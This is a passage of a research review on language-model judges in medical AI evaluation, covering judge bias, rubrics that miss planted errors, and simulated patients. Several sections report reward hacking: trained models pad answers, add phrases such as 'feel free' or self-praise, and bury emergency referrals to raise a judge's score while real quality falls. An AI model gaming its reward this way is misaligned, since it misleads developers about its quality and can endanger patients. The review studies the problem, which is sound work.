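Bias toward model-written text is harder to measure. The experts in the audit preferred the clinician's discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge gpt-oss-120b preferred the model's summary in 33.7% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that all six judges favoured model-written text.

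The main evidence that judges favor model-written text comes from moving the clinician's summary from first to second place. When a judge changed its verdict, it switched to the model's summary far more often than to the clinician's. But a judge that preferred whichever text came first would do the same. The difference between the experts' and the judge's overall preferences also suggests a bias toward model-written text, but random mistakes would narrow a majority as large as the experts' too. The evidence for position bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for a bias toward model-written text.

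If the bias toward model-written text is real, it probably isn't caused by judges recognising their own work. The Qwen model that wrote the model summaries was also one of the judges, but other judges favoured those summaries more strongly. The researchers suspect that judges give higher scores to stylistic features that many models share. If so, using a judge from another company would not remove the bias, and a model could appear to outperform clinicians because its writing style is similar to the judge's.

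### One rubric, two interpretations

Judges given the same rubric may not apply it the same way. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, wrote 40 cases about choosing devices such as stents to treat diseased blood vessels. Four models answered them, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored every answer against the same six criteria. The intraclass correlation between the judges was 0.153. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 89% of the available points, while GPT-4o gave it 57%.

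Each model received all 40 cases in one session, and for 15 of them Gemini gave answers that belonged to other cases. Claude often gave these answers credit for good medical reasoning, even though it concerned the wrong patient, while GPT-4o gave them almost no points on several criteria. Each case was worth up to 12 points, so the 15 mix-ups are enough to account for the whole 158-point gap.

Dinc and Ardic left out human ratings because they wanted to study how the judges disagreed, not which one was accurate. A nearly perfect score is hard to defend for advice about the wrong patient, so GPT-4o's interpretation seems safer. But no clinician scored the answers, and the low correlation alone can't show which judge was closer to the truth.

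The example also shows how a validated judge could fail later. If researchers had compared both judges with physicians only on answers about the right patient, they might have found little reason to prefer either judge. The choice would have mattered a great deal once they tested a system that mixed up patients.

Claude and GPT-4o, as judges, each scored the other's answers above its own. This differs from the leniency in MedQADE, but with only two judges it is weak evidence against self-preference.

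The correlation is less reliable than the contrast between 89% and 57%. Dinc and Ardic no longer had GPT-4o's case-by-case scores for two of the four models, so they reconstructed them from totals, though they had kept the scores for Gemini. Each judge also scored every answer only once, so some of the disagreement could be random variation between runs.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

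A more direct test is to add a known error to an answer and see whether its score falls. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written for three medical benchmarks: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A model generates LiveMedBench's rubrics from reference answers.

The researchers planted 13 types of error in medical answers, including wrong doses, made-up evidence and missed contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take a drug). Two models first had to agree that a given type of error could fit into an answer. Another model then added the error while leaving the rest of the answer almost unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and yet another model checked that the answer contained exactly one new error that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

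Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. They disagreed most about errors such as made-up evidence, which may make a reader more confident in a treatment without changing the recommended treatment.

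Farrow and colleagues then scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric and usual grader.

| Benchmark | Score fell after the error | Score unchanged | Score rose after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample, so its rubrics have fewer chances to catch an error. Longer rubrics didn't help much, though. Scores changed more often on questions with longer rubrics, but the extra changes were about as likely to favour the flawed answer as the original.

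Whether a criterion covered the changed fact mattered more. Three models labelled the HealthBench criteria written for individual questions as relevant or irrelevant to each planted error. The table shows the results for seven of the 13 error types.

| Planted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Answers with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
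| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Made-up evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold for action | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |

A doctor writing a rubric can predict that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong.

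If a rubric doesn't mention the dose, a physician using it would also leave the score unchanged when the dose is wrong. The results therefore don't contradict HealthBench's validation, which tested whether the grader and physicians marked the listed criteria the same way. Even perfect agreement would provide no information about errors that the rubric leaves out.

The graders were also partly at fault. About 59% of the answers with a wrong diagnosis had a relevant criterion, but the score fell for only 31%. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores for 31% of planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 40% and GLM 5.2 for 41%. GLM also gave the flawed answer a higher score 17% of the time, about twice as often as the other two. Some of these changes are random. When the team regraded the main HealthBench pairs with GPT-4.1, 13% had a different outcome.

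The same comparison offers some evidence on whether case-specific criteria are easier to mark than general ones, a question HealthBench's validation left open. The three graders agreed much more closely on case-specific criteria (kappas of 0.75 to 0.82) than on general ones (0.31 to 0.61). But the graders are all models, so they could be agreeing partly because they make the same errors.

Scores were also less sensitive to errors in the stronger models' answers. An error lowered the score 31% of the time in answers by o3, compared with 47% in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. Longer answers explain only some of the difference. If the pattern holds for other models, rubric scores will be least useful for finding mistakes in the systems developers are most likely to release.

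The planted errors are artificial, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Nobody verified that the original answers were free of errors. But trivial edits can't explain the results, because wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics missed most often, and the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care.

### What targeted criteria and searches recovered

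Farrow and colleagues next tried a rubric that described each of the 13 error types. GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the answers with made-up evidence, 86% of those that wrongly urged immediate care and 62% of those that recommended the wrong treatment. It still caught only 31% of wrong doses and 17% of wrong thresholds. It caught 2% of the answers from which an important instruction or precaution had been deliberately removed.

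The result for made-up evidence is much weaker than it looks. The team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated. With older real studies, it did so in eight of ten answers. GPT-4.1 apparently flagged studies it didn't recognise, and often couldn't distinguish new evidence from invented evidence. The criterion for failing to ask for more information was no more useful, because it flagged about 45% of the original answers.

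The team also tested whether web searches could find errors that the rubrics had missed. They selected 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original answer and the version with a planted error had received the same score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and judged whether the results supported it. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 89% of cases and judged it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

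Unlike another model's opinion, search results can bring in evidence from outside the models. But the procedure also flagged the original text in 55% of the pairs. Some of those flags may have been correct, since o3 makes mistakes too, but nobody checked. Until someone does, the method is better for choosing passages for a clinician to review than for producing a score.

### Why the favourable studies look different

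The task explains some of the difference between these results and the stronger ones. Judges do well when they can compare a text with a source, as the judge of record summaries could. The German audit cites another judge that checked individual statements against patient records. It agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Neither judge had to detect a wrong treatment threshold in an answer without a source to check it against.

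But the German judges also rated summaries, so the task can't explain everything. Format may be part of the reason. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the audit's judges agreed with experts at 0.52 to 0.88 when looking for errors, but only 0.20 to 0.50 when comparing discharge summaries. The experts also agreed less with one another on the discharge summaries, so it's hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the material.

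Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. On the same MedQADE answers, the judges' kappas with physicians ranged from 0.327 to 0.694. The models in the German audit mostly date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A recent open-weight model matched Claude Opus 5.5 in the Japanese HealthBench study, so open-weight models aren't necessarily worse. However, Farrow and colleagues found that even with newer graders, planted errors usually didn't lower the score.

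Some of the apparent conflict comes from how agreement was measured. For ratings on a scale, the audit used a statistic that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. On a five-point scale, a one-point disagreement counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point disagreement, so a judge that is consistently a little too generous can still score well. By this measure, the audit largely reproduced the finding from English-language studies that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On the report summaries, however, the same judges had larger average errors than the human benchmark and often gave ratings that were too high.

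A hospital deciding whether a system is safe also needs to know whether the judge catches dangerous errors, which an overall agreement figure doesn't measure. The South African study measured this directly, but its judges were given the specialists' diagnosis.

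## What happens when systems are trained on the judge's score

A validation study tests a judge on answers that nobody tailored to its scoring. When developers use the judge's score as a training reward, the system changes in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the judge's mistakes. The second dispute is whether a judge that was accurate in validation stays accurate when systems are trained on its score.

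### From rubric to reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. The model in training writes 16 answers to each question, and the judge marks them against the rubric. An answer earns points for the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids. Its reward is the fraction of available points it earns, from 0 to 1.

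The training algorithm then subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose four answers about ibuprofen and lisinopril deserve rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, so training discourages the two weaker answers. Now suppose the judge wrongly credits the last answer with a kidney warning worth 0.3. Its reward rises to 0.8, above the new average of 0.675, so training encourages more answers like it.

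Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs went through 12,519 questions five times, with about a million graded answers in total. Over that many answers, the judge's random mistakes matter little, but the model learns to produce any feature that the judge consistently overrates.

Developers apply a weaker form of the same pressure when they use a judge's scores to choose between prompts or model versions. If ten versions are equally good, and the judge's average score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3 points too high. If the judge also favours long answers, the winner will probably be one of the wordier ones. But the developer can only pick from versions that already exist. Training repeats the choice thousands of times, each time starting from a model shaped by earlier choices, so it can produce answers that no earlier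 version would have written.

The problem is older than rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues showed that training too hard on a learned reward model eventually lowers the quality the reward model was supposed to predict. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Rewards that rise while other scores fall

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One run used rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and another used rewards from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three models not used in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions against the same rubrics.

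With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the three outside models' score levelled off. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Ordinary validation would have given little warning of this. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 against medical experts' labels, not far below GPT-OSS-120B's 0.802 or the outside models' 0.797 to 0.809. Yet during training it gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not learned to exploit either judge.

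Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a clearer decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the largest fall. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rewards from Doubao-mini, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade its answers against two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score on the case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

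The same experiment suggests that using the rubric score to select training answers does less damage than using it as the reward. The model reached 66.3 on the physicians' general criteria after it was fine-tuned on ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. The comparison is imperfect because the model was copying those answers instead of exploring its own.

### Credit for things the answer does not contain

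In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Rewards rose while the score from three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) fell.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

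To find out how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, those figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the relevant content made a difference, but a surprisingly small one. The first two figures would be too high if GPT-5.5 failed to delete all of that content.

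Farrow and colleagues showed that rubrics often miss errors in answers. In the failure described here, the rubric includes the right item, but the judge credits an answer that lacks it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these undeserved credits into three roughly equal groups. In the first, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. In the second, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. In the third, the judge accepted something else on the same topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges they tested, which suggests that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

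In real training, several biases act at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated them by planting one known bias at a time. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored Qwen3-4B's answers, and a second copy of the judge added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer contained a chosen feature, such as the phrase "feel free" or self-praise. They then compared the scores with and without the bonus.

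The model learned to exploit the judge's planted bias in six of eight settings. On HealthBench questions, it was adding good wishes to the reader by about step 68 and "feel free" by step 91, but it took until step 460 to adopt self-praise. It learned features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score ended at 36.1 with the self-praise bonus and stayed slightly above its starting point with the other two. The experiment shows how a model finds a weakness, but the 0.5 bonus is very large, so it doesn't show how quickly a model would find a subtle one.

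### What changes in medical answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also took the run with the stronger judge, in which undeserved credits were fairly rare, and asked their three outside models, without showing them a rubric, to compare the system before and after training. The models preferred the trained system on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't.

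| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the system's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more false claims, largely because they contained more claims overall. The system also met 60% of the criteria that require a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but its safety rating fell slightly. A system can meet these criteria by advising every patient to see a doctor, whether or not the patient needs to.

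The comparison was somewhat biased against the trained system because the instructions favored the untrained system's style. The three models were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, which is a reasonable way to judge medical advice.

The rubrics help explain the drift. About 90% of their points reward an answer for including something, and under 9% depend on avoiding errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, 22.5% of points depend on avoiding these, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its questions.

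*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by naming one more item, even if it leaves out the key advice.

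After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

### Models as witnesses to the drift

Other models assigned all the falling scores described so far. The evidence that systems drift away from good medical answers therefore also lacks external ground truth, although physicians wrote some of the criteria the models applied.

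Yang and colleagues offer one reason to believe it. Claude's score rose and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing, whereas if Claude were just a harsher judge, its score would only be lower throughout. However, they acknowledge that a bias that changes along with the answers could produce the same curve. For example, a judge biased against long answers would lower its scores as the system's answers grew longer.

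Some of the teams compared their measuring models with human graders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 against physicians' marks on HealthBench's general criteria, close to the average physician's 0.65. It did worse on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 when the average physician scored 0.57. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team regraded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

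Models can also disagree sharply with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models choose between trained and untrained systems without a rubric, and counted only the pairs on which a model gave a consistent preference. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained system 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 93.6%. On science questions, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. With only one of these models as the judge, the effect of science training would have looked clear, but its direction would have depended on which model was used.

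MedQA checks the models against fixed answers to multiple-choice exam questions. After training, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and the 8B model's from 69.0% to 68.9%, so the models lost little medical knowledge. But a multiple-choice test can't detect a referral buried in the middle of a long reply, so these results don't refute the larger fall that DeepSeek reported.

### What the remedies achieved

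The table shows the final or late-training scores of four proposed remedies. Each row uses a different measure, so the rows are not comparable.

| Remedy | Tested by | Measure | Untrained | Ordinary rubric training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1 | 21.4 | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Dropping about half the criteria at random at each step | Yang and colleagues | Difficult HealthBench questions, marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 28.2 | 30.1 |
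| Paying for groups of criteria | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Physicians' general criteria, marked by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Checks for required content, plus rubric revision | Fan and Yoon | PubMedQA, fixed answers | 52.6 | 72.4 | 78.4 |

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy, and it worked fairly well against undeserved credit, but it did not fix the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating without a rubric still fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 with the weaker one. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also costs substantially more to run, which is why developers often use cheaper judges for training.

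There is less evidence for using several models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The same may be true of combining judges, because models' errors are correlated. *ConRub-Med*, which keeps only criteria that several models support, warns that errors in the criteria or the judge can still become training signals and reinforce unsafe answers.

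Dropping criteria at random makes it harder for the model to rely on one trick, because the trick doesn't earn points at every step. It slowed the decline but barely changed the peak (31.5, compared with 31.2). Stopping ordinary training at step 240 would have worked slightly better than continuing to step 600 with this remedy.

But the developer needs a measure other than the reward to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that requires no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. When that probability stops rising, the model has stopped learning what the rubric requires. The probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside models' score in all four main runs, but that score was the only standard they tested it against.

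The third remedy changes how points add up. If six equally weighted criteria are simply summed, an answer that includes five easy reminders but omits the instruction to go to hospital still gets five-sixths of the points. If the six form one group that earns points only when all of them are met, the same answer gets none. Grouping recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost, and asking the judge for a single overall score recovered about as many. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered only one point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. None of these changes returned the model to its level before training.

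In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge scores three things for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between training stages, the system rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to those the model keeps failing. On difficult HealthBench questions, the remedy raised the 4B model's accuracy score from 10.6 with ordinary training to 13.0, and removing the content and evidence checks lowered it by 1.2 points. But training with a different algorithm, Dr. GRPO, produced a score of 13.3 without the remedy, and 76.6% on PubMedQA. Each method was run only once, so the results don't show that the checks matter more than the choice of algorithm.

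Developers can also improve the rubric before training starts, as *RubricArmor* proposes. In *ClinAlign* (2026), doctor-verified rubrics led to better HealthBench scores than the draft rubrics did. Rubrics generated from general principles matched the verified ones on the same 7,034 questions, so doctors may not have to check every rubric.

### Gains that clinicians or fixed answers confirmed

Training on rubrics has also produced improvements that don't depend on a model's opinion. PubMedQA tests whether a model can tell if a study's abstract supports a "yes", "no" or "maybe" answer, and it scores responses against experts' labels. Ordinary rubric training raised accuracy by about 20 points for Qwen3-4B and 26 points for Qwen3-8B, but by less than four for a small Gemma model. The rubric for each training question included the experts' answer, so the reward carried outside information, and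 the gains appeared on test questions the models had not seen.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash through consultations with simulated patients. Another Gemini model graded each consultation on the diagnosis, management plan, questioning, communication, notes and style. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and untrained systems on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 87.6% of them. With that many cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 93%.

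This loop was almost closed during training. Gemini models wrote the cases, played the patients and did the grading, and the system being trained was also a Gemini model. Clinicians still clearly preferred the resulting system, which suggests that training in such a loop does not always lead a system away from clinicians' judgement.

Several features may have protected it. The grader saw the full case file, including the diagnosis, which the system in training had to work out by asking questions. The case writer drew on an existing collection of symptoms and diseases instead of inventing the clinical findings freely. The scoring also penalised padding, repeated questions and critical safety failures, so it covered some faults that other rubrics left out. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also a far more capable model than the small Qwen models in the other experiments. Liévin and colleagues did not test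 these explanations separately.

The clinicians read what the system wrote but did not treat the patients, so their preference is the weakest type of anchor. That preference was strongest for complete information gathering (90.7%) and weaker for an appropriate management plan (75.3%). In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, completeness improved while accuracy fell, and clinicians reading a transcript may favour completeness for the same reason that it scores well on a rubric. Still, they preferred the trained system's plan in three-quarters of the comparisons, which would be hard to explain if the training had only made the system more thorough.

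## Can simulated patients replace real ones?

The system that clinicians preferred in *ResidencyRL* had learned by questioning simulated patients, and other developers use simulated patients to test finished products. The third dispute is over whether these patients can replace real ones, which concerns the inputs to an evaluation rather than the grading. Even a perfect grader would give a misleading result if simulated patients volunteered symptoms that real ones leave out.

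### A suicide-safety test run by models

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model grades the conversation.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas for the simulated users. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. Each persona also has an age, a clinical history and a level of disclosure (how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts). Models wrote biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked them.

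Early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team changed the instructions to make the simulated users more realistic, and told them to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful. Many then left in apparent frustration.

The rubric has five dimensions.

| Dimension | Best practice | High potential for harm |
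|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Recognises statements that suggest suicide risk | Misses or ignores them |
| Confirms risk | Asks a clear, direct question about safety | Doesn't ask when there may be a risk |
| Guides to human care | Gives specific crisis resources and encourages human support | Gives no crisis resources when they are needed, or tries to replace human help |
| Supportive conversation | Validates the user's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Minimises the problem, or blames or shames the user |
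| Follows AI boundaries | Reminds the user of the limits of AI | Encourages reliance on AI instead of people, or gives harmful information |

The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. A "yes" means that the chatbot did something wrong. The judge then rates that dimension as either high potential for harm or suboptimal and moves on to the next one. A chatbot gets the best rating only if every answer is "no". Developers can see which failure decided the rating, but a single answer can move a rating from best to worst.

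The team recommends two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns. In May 2026 it estimated that testing one company's model this way cost about $220.

### What the clinicians confirmed

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with six licensed clinicians, all employed by Spring Health. Two were psychologists and four were counsellors or family therapists, with eight to 21 years of experience. They rated 90 simulated conversations from an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. The chatbots tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

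The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81. That comparison favours the judge, as a similar one favoured MedHELM's jury. But when the team added the judge as an extra rater, overall agreement barely changed, at 0.76. Three other judge models did about as well as GPT-4o.

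This is good evidence that the judge can apply the rubric, but the four judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that a majority of the clinicians considered high potential for harm. The clinicians had also trained together and worked for the same company, so outside clinicians might agree less.

The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians gave them a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns, but only 3 for how realistically they communicated. These ratings exclude one clinician who had helped write the personas. Clinicians said repetition was the least realistic feature.

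Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona's intended level 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician rated the risk lower than intended. Ratings of disclosure matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, when random guessing among the three levels would have matched about 33% of the time.

The disclosure result is a serious problem for the test. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and VERA-MH can't measure how well chatbots handle them if the simulated users meant to be guarded don't seem guarded. The judge also agreed with clinicians more closely when users disclosed their thoughts openly, although the groups were small. If real users are less open, the judge may be less accurate with them.

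The study therefore shows that clinicians and the judge grade the same simulated conversation alike, but nobody compared the simulated users with real people at risk, so it doesn't show that the two talk the same way. Higher realism ratings wouldn't have settled this either, because clinicians know how patients talk to therapists, and Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually more direct with chatbots. In the earlier *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians gave simulated users an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism, and the developers still accepted that the test was only as good as the role-play.

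Spring Health has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to reduce the repetition, so the realism ratings may be out of date.

### Replacing simulated users with members of the public

The best test of simulated users in medicine comes from the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reasonable person should consider.

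Researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it the same scenarios, told it it had no medical knowledge, and asked it to use simple language and not invent symptoms. It consulted the same three chatbots in a total of 300 conversations.

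| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot's help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, but those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

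In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their answer. The chatbots typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them.

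The simulated users reproduced just over half of the fall in naming conditions. They showed none of the fall in choosing the right care, where they did as well as the chatbots alone. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would have thought the chatbots gave people useful advice about where to go for help.

Simulated users could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line through the results for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did ten points better on a scenario, people did too. For the level of care, the slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 across chatbots. For naming conditions, they ranged from −0.17 to −0.01, so there was no sign of a relationship.

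The slopes for the level of care may make the simulation look worse than it was. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated users were all right or all wrong, so their scores were 0% or 100%, while people's scores varied less across combinations. A simulator could therefore rank the scenarios perfectly and still have a slope well below 1. But such agreement among simulated users is unrealistic, and it can't explain why there was no relationship for naming conditions.

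The study tested only one way of simulating users, with a model from 2024, so a newer simulator might do better. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it differently. Even so, the results with simulated users did not predict the results with people who received the same instructions and used the same chatbots.

### Simulated shoppers and simulated students

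Researchers have found similar problems outside medicine. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with help from a GPT-4o agent. They chose tasks that simulated users had completed anywhere from zero to five times in five attempts.

American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users had always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded in three of five attempts. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% would produce five failures in a row about a third of the time. People would then do better on that task than the simulated users' score suggested.

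The differences between groups are less likely to be due to chance, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated scores. Among Americans, the average gap between human and simulated success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, the gap was 13.0 points for the Standard American English group, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India.

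Simulated users were also about twice as likely as human users to use polite phrases in a message. The researchers blamed the user for 62% of failed conversations with humans but only 40% of those with simulated users. Simulated users followed their instructions more precisely, so the test revealed fewer of the misunderstandings that real customers would cause. These were shopping tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues say the findings still need to be tested in healthcare. They expect differences in personal style to matter more in longer medical conversations.

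One remedy is to train the simulator on conversations with real people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked people to answer questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. They used some of those conversations to train a simulated user and tested it on other questions. The table shows how strongly three methods' predictions correlated with people's accuracy across questions.

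| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the chatbot alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training clearly improved the simulator. Before training, it predicted people's results less well than a test with no user did, so adding a simulated user doesn't automatically make an evaluation more realistic. Even after training, its predictions were only slightly better than those from testing the Llama model alone.

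### Patients who forget, ramble and hold things back

*VeriSim* tries to make simulated patients more realistic by making them harder to understand. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, drew on research about how patients communicate to define six kinds of difficulty:

- poor memory
- limited health literacy
- strong emotion
- a rambling style
- reluctance to discuss stigmatised subjects
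- fixed beliefs, such as a self-diagnosis from the internet

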